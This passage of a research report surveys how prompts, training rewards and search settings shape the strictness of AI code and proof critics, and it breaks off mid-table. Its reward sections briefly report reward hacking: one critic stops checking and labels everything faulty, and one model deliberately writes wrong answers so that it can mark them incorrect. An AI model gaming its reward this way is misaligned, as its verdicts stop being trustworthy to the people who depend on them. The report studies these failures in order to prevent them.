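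CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) compares configurations of the model on about 100 known issues from open-source pull requests. A "junior reviewer" at medium effort caught the most issues when all comments were counted, but its precision was only 26.4%. A "senior reviewer" at extra-high effort had a precision of 28.6%. CodeRabbit changed the reasoning effort along with the persona, so either could explain the difference.

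### Assuming that the work is faulty

The prompt "Find the bug in this function" implies that the function has a bug. The closest controlled evidence on this kind of wording comes from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which tests how judges of AI agents respond to a claim that the agent did badly or well. Each claim contradicted the verdict that the judge had reached without it. The table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that the claim turned into wrong ones.

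| Test set | Sound work condemned after a claim of failure | Failed work approved after a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
| AJ-Bench Deep Search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five sets, prompts more easily led a judge to condemn good work than to approve bad work. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, most of which had passed. Telling a judge outright that an agent performed poorly is a stronger cue than asking it to "find the bug", so an ordinary review prompt probably has a smaller effect.

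A presumption of fault may sometimes be useful, because critics err in different directions on different tasks. *OSReward* (2026) covers judges of computer-use agents, which operate software through its screen as a person would. Most of these judges were too lenient. Accepting an unfinished task as a success was every judge's most common error and made up about two-thirds of all errors. *OSReward* suggests telling judges explicitly to verify that the task is complete, but does not test this. Wording that corrects those judges could worsen a code reviewer that already rejects too much.

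A prompt that demands a fixed number of faults goes further than one that implies a fault exists. There seem to be no controlled tests of such prompts, but part of their effect can be calculated. If a critic must report five faults in a function that contains two, its precision can't exceed 40%. Suppose instead that 10 out of 100 programs contain one fault each and the rest contain none. A critic that must name three faults per program produces 300 findings, of which at most 10 can be real, so even a perfect critic would have a precision of about 3%. A quota makes sense only if a later step discards most of the findings, or if the work is known to contain at least that many faults.

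### Asking for explanations and fixes

A request for an explanation seems neutral, or even likely to make a critic more careful. Jin and Chen tested whether it changes the verdict. They took 737 pairs of short Python programs, one correct and one buggy, from three sets of programming tasks: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models read a requirement and a program, without running the code, and decided whether the program met the requirement. The researchers used three prompts:

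- **Direct:** answer yes or no.
- **Direct + Explain:** answer yes or no, and briefly explain why.
- **Full:** answer yes or no. If the answer is no, explain the problem with reference to particular lines or behaviours, then correct the code.

These are the results on HumanEval:

| Model | Correct programs rejected: Direct | Direct + Explain | Full | Buggy programs accepted: Direct | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
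| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

Requiring an explanation alone had mixed effects. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct programs when they had to give a reason, but Mistral also accepted more than twice as many buggy ones. All five models rejected more correct programs under the Full prompt than under the Direct prompt.

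The tradeoff was poor for GPT-4o. On MBPP, the richer prompts eliminated its 19 wrongful acceptances but raised its wrongful rejections from 184 to 451, or about 14 more rejections of correct code for each additional bug caught.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that models gave in 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half, the models claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input to demonstrate it. In another 14% they added a requirement that the task didn't contain, in 13% they claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using < in place of ≤, and in 12% they misread the task. They rarely complained about style or speed. A severity bar would have removed few of these objections, because most were claims that the program gave wrong answers.

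The Full prompt's request for an explanation probably influenced the verdict. The written explanation can't have led a model like GPT-4o, which does no hidden reasoning, to reject the code, because the prompt asks for the verdict first. But two of the prompt's three steps apply only after a "no", which may have made "no" look like the expected answer. GPT-4o's contradictions fit this account. In 93% of the 61 cases where its explanation conflicted with its verdict, it had rejected the program and then described it as correct.

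### What a replication changed

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave the same programs and prompts to six newer models from six vendors, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Farrag also added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks and checked whether the programs labelled correct really were correct.

| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected: Direct | Full |
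|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

In the first two rows, the newer models rejected about a third as many correct programs as the older ones. Both rows use the same programs and scoring, so better labels can't explain the difference. Sampling settings, system prompts and the way Farrag accessed the models also changed, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

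#### Faulty labels

The audit first examined the tests that came with the programs. Each MBPP test defined a function containing three assertions, or checks on the program's output, but never called the function, so any program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, no buggy program passed, but 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries failed.

Those 533 entries also covered only 91 distinct tasks, so one bad label could count several times. Eight faulty programs that had been labelled correct accounted for 46 entries. Farrag removed the duplicates, ran the strongest public tests available and excluded programs whose labels didn't match the test results. On the remaining programs, asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7).

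Some labels were still wrong after this audit. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. A model that rejected this program was right, but its answer counted as a false rejection.

Farrag then examined all 135 audited "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected under the Full prompt. Of these, 77 had real defects, 29 were ambiguous, 23 showed no defect, and the other six kept their earlier classification. A model had already named the defect in 29 of the 39 programs that this check newly found to be defective.

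After these corrections, the increase from Direct to Full was 2.2 points. This figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest for defects in programs that models had rejected and may have missed some in programs they accepted. The increase also depends on what counts as a fault. Some programs failed only at numeric limits, such as when an integer became too large for Java to store. If those programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%. A reviewer might consider such a failure serious in a banking system but a nitpick in a teaching exercise.

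#### What remains of the original claim

As in the original study, all six newer models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain and fix, by 2.6 to 8.3 points on the audited labels. Under Farrag's main ways of scoring, the Full prompt produced 1.37 to 1.51 times as many false rejections as Direct, close to the 1.45 times in the original study. However, the newer results don't support the impression that a detailed review prompt makes current models reject most correct code.

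The formulas for discrimination and threshold help explain why. Under the original scoring, the Full prompt reduced acceptance of buggy programs from 11.5% to 7.9% in Jin and Chen's study, and from 6.8% to 5.6% in Farrag's. Applied to the average rates, which gives only a rough result, the formulas yield:

| | d′, Direct | d′, Full | c, Direct | c, Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | 1.40 | 1.14 | −0.50 | −0.84 |
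| Farrag | 2.53 | 2.42 | −0.23 | −0.38 |

In both studies, the Full prompt made the models stricter but no better at telling correct programs from buggy ones. The newer models were already much better at this, and the prompt changed their strictness less.

Stronger models were also less sensitive to the prompt. The increase was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. The choice of model had a larger effect than the wording. With the same Direct prompt and the audited labels, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. A team that finds its critic too strict may gain more from trying another model than from rewriting the prompt.

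#### When few programs are buggy

When few programs are buggy, even a low rate of false rejection can make many of a critic's rejections wrong. At the adjudicated rates, if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the Direct prompt rejects 9.9 buggy programs and 3.3 correct ones, so a quarter of its rejections are wrong. The Full prompt rejects the same number of buggy programs but 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections are wrong (34.7%, by Farrag's calculation). If 30 of the 100 programs are buggy, the Full prompt's share of wrong rejections falls to 12.1%.

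The two extra false rejections come with almost no improvement in bug detection, since acceptance of buggy programs falls only from 1.0% to 0.8%. If a pipeline uses only the critic's verdict, the prompt should therefore not ask for anything else.

Explanations and proposed fixes can make a rejection more useful to a developer. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted error, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the task's tests. Jin and Chen found that explanations matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, but a model can point to the right line without choosing the benchmark's name for the mistake. As a hypothetical example, if a developer needed 20 minutes to check a bare rejection and 5 to check an explained one, the 13.2 rejections from the Direct prompt would take about four and a half hours, and the 15.2 from the Full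 prompt about an hour and a quarter. Farrag did not time any developers.

Applying the fixes automatically is riskier. For programs still judged correct after adjudication, 28.9% of the proposed fixes broke the program or failed to run. At that rate, a pipeline that applied every fix would repair about nine of the ten buggy programs and damage one or two of the 90 correct ones. Jin and Chen proposed running each fix against tests before accepting the rejection.

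These numbers come from short, self-contained functions with written requirements. Farrag could settle most disputes by running a program on a suitable input. Studies of critics that review essays or papers have no such check, so they may unknowingly count correct objections as false. How often this happens depends heavily on the test set. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's review of 50 objections to mathematical solutions, only one revealed a probable labelling mistake.

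## Training and search methods that control strictness

A prompt mostly moves a critic along its existing precision-recall curve. Training can improve the curve, but it also sets a threshold for objecting, often without anyone choosing it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned the most. A critic trained this way learns to object whenever objecting increases its average reward, so its strictness depends on how critiques are rewarded.

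### CriticGPT

OpenAI published CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that critiques Python code, in June 2024. For most of its training data, contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in review. In one case, they changed a function that should return *n* separate lists so that it returned the same list *n* times, which meant that editing one edited them all. OpenAI also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

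Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did the critique catch the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

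OpenAI trained a reward model to predict contractors' overall rating of a critique, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT's strictness came from how heavily the contractors marked down an invented fault compared with a missed one, not from a number anyone chose.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when the code had a planted bug they knew to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier ratings were the reason. However, training on planted bugs also taught the critic to leave out many types of error that were rare among them.

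#### Force Sampling Beam Search

After training, OpenAI added a search procedure that makes the critic write longer critiques than it otherwise would, then picks one of them:

1. Make the critic begin a finding by adding the marker that opens a quotation from the code. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Make each of those two begin another finding, and sample four continuations of each. Keep the best two of the eight new critiques.
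4. Repeat step 3 twice more. The four rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, choose the critique with the highest value of `rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights`.

Here `rm_score` is the reward model's score, and `num_highlights` is the number of quoted passages the critique comments on, which is roughly its number of findings. `LENGTH_MODIFIER` is a bonus for each quoted passage.

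Suppose the search has produced three critiques of the `average` function from the start of this report. The scores are invented, and the highest total in each column is in bold.

| Critique | Highlights | `rm_score` | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the skipped first score | 1 | 1.6 | **1.6** | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Adds the crash on an empty list | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.9** | 2.5 |
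| Adds the false claim about division and the nitpick about `sum` | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | **2.9** |

The modifier is the largest drop in the reward model's score that the search will accept for one more finding, so a higher modifier makes the critic stricter. With a modifier of 0, the search picks the shortest critique, which misses the crash. At 0.2, it picks the critique that lists both real bugs and nothing else. At 0.5, precision falls to one half, and recall doesn't improve because both bugs were already found at 0.2.

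McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which produced an average of two, three, four and five highlights per critique. Their default was the one that produced four. A team can change the modifier without retraining the critic.

#### The trade-off in practice

On code with naturally occurring bugs, larger modifiers produced more comprehensive critiques but also more invented faults and nitpicks. Without the search, CriticGPT was less strict ("more conservative"), with much higher precision than ChatGPT but lower recall.

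That comparison is slightly unfair to CriticGPT, because ChatGPT had more training overall. Against a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall even without the search. So training on critiques had made the critic better at telling real problems from false ones, as well as shifting its threshold. The search couldn't replace that training. When McAleese and colleagues applied the same search and reward model to ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision.

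In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a balance between comprehensiveness and false objections that no modifier did. They started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented faults and nitpicks. A second person preferred them to an unassisted contractor's critiques more than 60% of the time.

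McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which balance between recall and invented faults would most improve the human ratings used to train ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive. Higher recall isn't automatically better, because people sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about an invented fault.

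The team also tried CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic named a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic was useful outside code, but about three-quarters of its objections didn't substantially change the rating.

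### Rewarding only the verdict

Human ratings are slow to collect. A simpler reward compares the critic's verdict with a known label, giving the critic a point for rejecting flawed work or accepting sound work. This discourages invented faults on sound work, because a critic that invents one will probably reach the wrong verdict. But a critic that rejects flawed work earns the full reward whatever fault it names. A critic that rejected `average` only because of the division would earn as much as one that noticed the skipped score, and training would reinforce both.

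The critic may also stop looking for faults. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic of competitive-programming solutions on a set in which 85% of the programs were faulty. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, the reward kept rising while accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The critic's average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one. It could be right 85% of the time in training by always answering "faulty" without checking anything.

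In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer mathematics questions and then critique its own answers. When they rewarded only the critiques, the model appeared to take a shortcut by deliberately writing wrong answers and then marking them all as incorrect.

Critics that check proofs often reach the correct verdict for bad reasons, and a long proof gives them many places to find the wrong fault. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated in detail. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation agreed with the experts' for only 55% of all the invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons, compared with 2% in the restaurant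 study.

*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which another model checks the critic's outputs for garbled reasoning. In one stretch of training, this check flagged between 0.6% and 2% of them. It doesn't reassess the mathematics, so a fluent description of an invented fault would still pass.

### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek tackled invented faults directly in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list the problems in a mathematical proof and then give it a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale. The first version's reward had two parts. R_format was 1 if the output had the required form and 0 otherwise.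 R_score depended on how close the critic's score, s′, was to the experts' score, s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has the weakness described above, so they added a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks whether the faults named in a critique exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of critiques for this purpose, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. Under its instructions, a critique gets 0 if all the faults it names are unreasonable and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all of them hold up, provided that the score fits the faults and the wording is accurate. The full reward is

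R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score can't make up for an invented fault. For a proof that experts scored 0, correctly formatted critiques would earn the following:

| Critique | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, naming only a real fatal fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, naming one real fault and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
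| Score 0, naming only an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 1, naming no fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the last row shows, the meta-verifier does not check for missed faults. It is instructed to pass a critique that names none, even if the proof has obvious errors. R_meta therefore protects only precision, and only R_score penalizes the critic for approving flawed proofs. Neither term rewards a critic for finding every fault. If a proof has three fatal errors, a critic that names one and scores the proof 0 earns the full reward.

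R_meta also raises the probability threshold above which the critic should report a small gap. Suppose the critic assigns probability p to the gap being real, and the correct score for the proof is 0.5 if it is and 1 if it isn't. With R_score alone, reporting the gap gives a reward of 1 if it is real and 0.5 if it isn't, while not reporting it gives 0.5 and 1 respectively, so reporting has the higher expected reward when p is above 1/2. With a perfect meta-verifier, reporting a gap that isn't real gives 0, so reporting has the higher expected reward only when p is above 2/3. For a fatal fault, the threshold stays at 1/2, because wrongly scoring a correct proof 0 already gave no reward under R_score alone.

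With the new reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, so some of the increase may come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

Shao and colleagues used the same idea to train the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment, which included a meta-verification score. A worthless proof with an accurate assessment earns 0.24, but the same proof earns nothing if the model calls it perfect.

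#### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the critic needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues labelled them with this procedure:

1. Have the critic write *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, run *m* meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm its findings.
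3. Look at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, give the proof that score.
4. If no analysis found a valid problem, label the proof correct. Discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

As an invented example, let *n* be 8. Suppose each analysis of a flawed proof has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, and each analysis of a sound proof has a 5% chance of inventing a fault that survives the checks. Suppose also that all analyses that report a fault give the same score. If one valid analysis is enough (*k* = 1), the procedure labels 83% of flawed proofs and 34% of sound ones as flawed. With *k* = 2, those figures fall to 50% and 6%, and proofs with exactly one valid analysis go to experts or are thrown away.

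In both cases, 17% of flawed proofs pass as correct because none of the eight analyses finds the flaw. A higher *k* protects sound proofs, but only more analyses or a better critic can reduce these misses. The calculation assumes independent errors, whereas a model may repeat the same mistake in all eight analyses.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but give no figures. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training a Nemotron model for olympiad mathematics, reuses much of the meta-verification prompt, but only to prepare training examples. The finished system doesn't run the check when it solves problems.

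### Correct work in the training data

Kong and colleagues compared rewarding a critic only for its verdict with rewarding it for its explanation too. Their meta-verifier was given the experts' annotations and lowered a critique's score for missed errors as well as bad reasons. They judged the result by whether the critic's verdicts matched the experts', so the meta-verifier wasn't used to evaluate the effect of its own scores.

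The table shows the results on 94 proofs held out of training. The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and threshold (c), calculated from the published rates. From the third row on, each row adds one change to the row above.

| Version of the critic | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 67.3% | 34.5% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
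| Reward for verdict and explanation | 72.1% | 33.9% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| More expert-labelled proofs, mostly flawed | 79.8% | 43.2% | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| More correct proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% | 1.63 | 0.08 |
| Accept only if eight passes all accept | 85.0% | 20.6% | 1.86 | −0.11 |

Rewarding only the verdict mainly made the critic stricter. Rewarding the explanation as well did better, but the test was small, so the gain of 4.8 percentage points on invalid proofs amounts to fewer than five proofs.

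The choice of training proofs had a much larger effect. Kong and colleagues had picked difficult proofs for experts to label, and many of those turned out to be flawed. Training on more of them made the critic reject more valid and invalid proofs alike, without getting better at telling them apart. They then added about 1,200 correct proofs, which models had produced by repairing flawed ones using the experts' corrections. False rejections fell by more than half, and the critic still caught nearly as many invalid proofs. Because a repaired proof closely resembles the flawed original, the critic may have had to learn to identify actual errors instead of judging proofs by their appearance.

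Yang and colleagues found the same kind of effect on shorter mathematics answers. A critic trained on one correct and one incorrect answer per question judged 78.6% of answers correctly, compared with 74.9% for one trained on a random sample containing mostly incorrect answers. CriticGPT was also trained mostly on buggy code. These results suggest that a critic also needs plenty of correct work in its training data, preferably work that looks as if it might be wrong, although planting more errors is an easy way to produce training material.

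### Choosing a threshold through the reward

A developer can also set strictness deliberately by making one correct verdict worth more than the other. Suppose a correct rejection earns A, a correct acceptance earns B, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. If the critic thinks the work is flawed with probability p, rejecting it pays when

pA > (1 − p)B, or p > B ÷ (A + B)

Yang and colleagues tried this with rewards of 0.8 for correctly rejecting an answer and 0.6 for correctly accepting one. Under the formula, the critic should reject an answer when the chance that it is wrong is above 43%, compared with 50% for equal rewards. As expected, the critic accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones. Swapping the two rewards, which raises the threshold to 57%, had the opposite effect.

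Deng and colleagues tested a "false-positive penalty" that makes the critic stricter, because they define a false positive as a faulty program that the critic accepts. On the harder half of their test, a penalty of 0.5 reduced the share of faulty programs accepted from about 11% to 7%, but raised the share of correct programs rejected from 23% to 37%. In a set of 420 faulty and 210 correct programs, that means about 15 fewer faulty programs accepted and 29 more correct programs rejected. The estimated d′, which measures how well the critic tells faulty programs from correct ones, fell slightly from 1.96 to 1.78, so there was no sign that the penalty improved this ability. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of their final critic, Arbiter.

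Arbiter's reward scheme discourages it from inventing faults by favoring rejections backed by evidence. To earn most of the reward for a rejection, Arbiter has to write a small program that generates a valid input on which the faulty code fails. A correct rejection without a working counterexample earns at most about 0.25, while a correct rejection with one, or a correct acceptance, can earn 1.

This makes Arbiter more lenient when it can't demonstrate a suspected fault. If it estimates a 70% chance that a program is faulty but can't break it, rejecting would earn roughly 0.2 on average and accepting would earn 0.3. With the penalty of 0.5, accepting would earn −0.05 on average, so rejecting would be the better choice.

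Training with the evidence rule raised Arbiter's average verdict accuracy from 71% to 87%, and the share of faulty programs it could break from 41% to 63%. The reward did not depend on whether Arbiter's written explanations were correct, so three competitive programmers checked 400 of them and judged 83% to be correct. Among explanations that came with a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 72% of the correct ones and 10% of the others. A working counterexample is therefore a reasonable sign that the explanation is right, at least for programs that can be run on chosen inputs.

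#### Rewards based on the revision

Many critics are meant to help another model improve its answer, so an obvious reward is whether the revised answer is right. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried three versions of this reward on school mathematics problems. Two produced critics that were too lenient: they rarely led the other model to spoil a correct answer, but they did little to fix wrong ones. The third rewarded corrections more heavily and produced a critic that fixed more wrong answers but didn't reduce the damage to correct ones.

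The size of the rewards explains much of this. The table compares two of those versions with the rewards in *ReCrit* (2026), a method for training models to critique scientific answers. The last column shows how likely a flaw must be before objecting raises the expected reward, assuming an objection is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong.

| Reward scheme | Wrong answer fixed | Wrong answer stays wrong | Right answer stays right | Right answer broken | Threshold |
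|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, correct revision | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Xi and colleagues, weighted towards correction | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 17% |
| *ReCrit* | 1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −1 | 59% |

The second scheme makes it worthwhile to challenge an answer that is probably right, because changing a right answer to a wrong one loses only 0.2. Under *ReCrit*, the same mistake loses 1.6. The penalty for leaving a wrong answer uncorrected is kept small so that the model doesn't learn to revise blindly.

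In practice, an objection may break a right answer more easily than it fixes a wrong one, because the other model has to find the solution to fix it. If objections fix 30% of wrong answers and break 60% of right ones, the threshold for the first scheme rises from 50% to 67%. That could be why the scheme produced such a lenient critic.

Xi and colleagues found that each reward they based on revisions made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers but worse at judging the other kind. They therefore trained the critic in two stages, first rewarding only correct verdicts, then rewarding correct revisions and, to a lesser degree, correct verdicts. On the MATH benchmark, a critic with 3 billion parameters then judged 83% of answers correctly, compared with 69% for the best earlier method that rewarded only revisions. Revised answers improved less over that method, with 48.6% correct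 compared with 46.1%. Without a critic, the model answered 36.9% correctly.

### Training GPT-5-Codex as a reviewer

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code in isolation. A reviewer of real software often can't tell whether a change is wrong without seeing the rest of the program. For example, removing a check for missing data could be a serious bug or a harmless clean-up, depending on whether another file already makes the same check.

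In later work at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues had people assess reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5-Codex specifically to review code, aiming to raise the ratio of useful comments to noise. Its comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those of GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't described the reward in detail, so it isn't clear how the training discouraged invented faults. *Sphinx* (2026) describes one possible approach for code review, which rewards comments for covering the items on a checklist and uses a length adjustment to encourage concise ones. Without that adjustment, the checklist would reward a reviewer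 for mentioning everything it could think of. The adjustment has the opposite effect to CriticGPT's bonus for extra highlights.

Trębacz's team also varied how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use for each review. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious issues known from earlier reviews. More computation mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. When the team reduced computation, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test included only issues that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show whether new problems raised by longer reviews were real.

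## The first stage: collecting candidate objections

A critic allowed to report only well-founded faults has to look for faults and judge them at the same time. A later check can remove a false objection, but it can't recover a real fault that the critic left out. Many pipelines therefore use a *finder stage* to collect candidate findings and a separate *filter stage* to decide which to keep.

Under the threshold rule, the finder can set a much lower bar when another model reads the candidates, because V is only a little computation and F is close to zero as long as the filter removes the false ones. If checking a candidate is equivalent to losing ten seconds of a developer's time, and missing the bug would waste an hour, the finder should pass on any candidate with more than a 0.3% chance of being right. Real filters let some false findings through, so the practical threshold is higher,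 but still far below the 21% calculated earlier for a human reader.

### Permissive instructions

Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 4.8 suggests a prompt for this stage that includes the line "Your goal here is coverage". Under this prompt, the model should report every issue it finds, including uncertain and minor ones, and leave filtering for importance or confidence to a separate step. It should also give each finding a confidence level and an estimated severity, so that a later stage can rank them.

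Anthropic adds that developers can use the prompt without a second step, which makes sense for a model that follows cautious prompts literally. The reader then has to filter the objections, using the confidence and severity labels as a guide. Anthropic publishes no measurements of the prompt's effect.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also moved towards permissive prompts. In *Building a better Bugbot*, Kaplan describes how the team had to restrain early versions of its reviewer to limit false positives. After Cursor rebuilt the reviewer as an agent that chose where to look, it became too cautious, so the team switched to prompts that told it to investigate every suspicious pattern and lean towards flagging.

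A single sentence in the prompt can greatly change how many objections an AI critic raises. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) gave AI auditors short Python programs that had passed their visible tests. Of these, 110 failed a hidden set of tests and 150 passed it. In a trial on 56 of the faulty programs, telling the auditor to find what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number it flagged from 10 to 25. In a larger comparison, the instruction raised the share of faulty programs flagged by 31 percentage points and the share of correct programs flagged by 21.

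Permissive wording can't help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to apply it. *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall*, by the code-review vendor Kodus, describes an AI reviewer checking code that passed a user-supplied web address to `Kernel#open`, a Ruby function that can make network requests. The reviewer discussed security risks near that line but missed that an attacker could choose where the request went, even though the prompt listed that type of bug. Most of the prompt changes Kodus tried had no effect beyond normal variation between runs.

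### Repeated passes

Another way to find more is to run the same finder several times and merge the results. If each pass finds a given fault with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k passes finds it is

1 − (1 − r)^k

With an r of 30%, five passes would find 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the faults.

Measured gains are much smaller. The table compares the formula with Dong's results and two other tests. *SWR-Bench* (2025) uses 1,000 real pull requests and counts how many of the human reviewers' change requests a model also raises. In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), agents operate apps through the screen to look for planted errors.

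| Work reviewed | Passes | Recall, one pass | Recall if passes were independent | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 8 | 10.7% | 60% | 30.0% |
| Pull requests | 10 | 13.9% | 78% | 30.4% |
| Apps, DeepSeek model | 4 | 21.1% | 61% | 35.8% |
| Apps, GLM model | 4 | 24.7% | 68% | 45.3% |

Each additional pass also tends to add less. For the DeepSeek model, the second pass added 8.2 percentage points and the fourth only 2.1. On SWR-Bench, most of the benefit came from the first five passes.

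The main reason is that some faults are much harder to spot than others. Suppose a critic finds half of the faults 60% of the time and never finds the other half. One pass has a recall of 30%, as in the example above. Five passes raise recall to 49%, and more passes can't raise it above 50%. The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, so it overstates the gain from extra passes when there are faults the critic never finds.

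Some of these blind spots may lie in the task description. In Dong's study, three models failed to catch 57 of the 110 faulty programs in any of twenty readings. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57 cases, the specification didn't settle the behaviour that the hidden tests checked. Rereading the program is unlikely to help a critic find a violation of a requirement that nobody wrote down.

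Repetition also adds false findings. The share of correct programs that Dong's auditor flagged rose from about 4.5% after one reading to 16% after eight. By the signal-detection formulas, d′ was 0.45 for one reading and 0.47 for eight, while c fell from 1.47 to 0.76. Merging the readings therefore had almost the same effect as lowering the threshold. Dong counted any blocking objection to a faulty program as a success, even if it named the wrong fault, so the real gain may be smaller.

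*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) shows one way this can happen. Models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the reference vulnerabilities they found at least once, 85% appeared in every scan, while half of their other reports appeared in only one. Further scans mostly repeated the known findings and added new doubtful ones. Some of the other reports may have been real, because the reference list came from Snyk's own analysis tool. True findings were less stable on SWR-Bench, where five runs of one model shared only 27 correct findings. Human reviewers' requests are partly a matter of taste, which may make them harder to predict consistently.

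#### Kodus's experiment

Kodus measured the trade-off on 136 known bugs from five repositories. Its "heavy" configuration ran the finder several times and merged the candidates.

| | True findings | False findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
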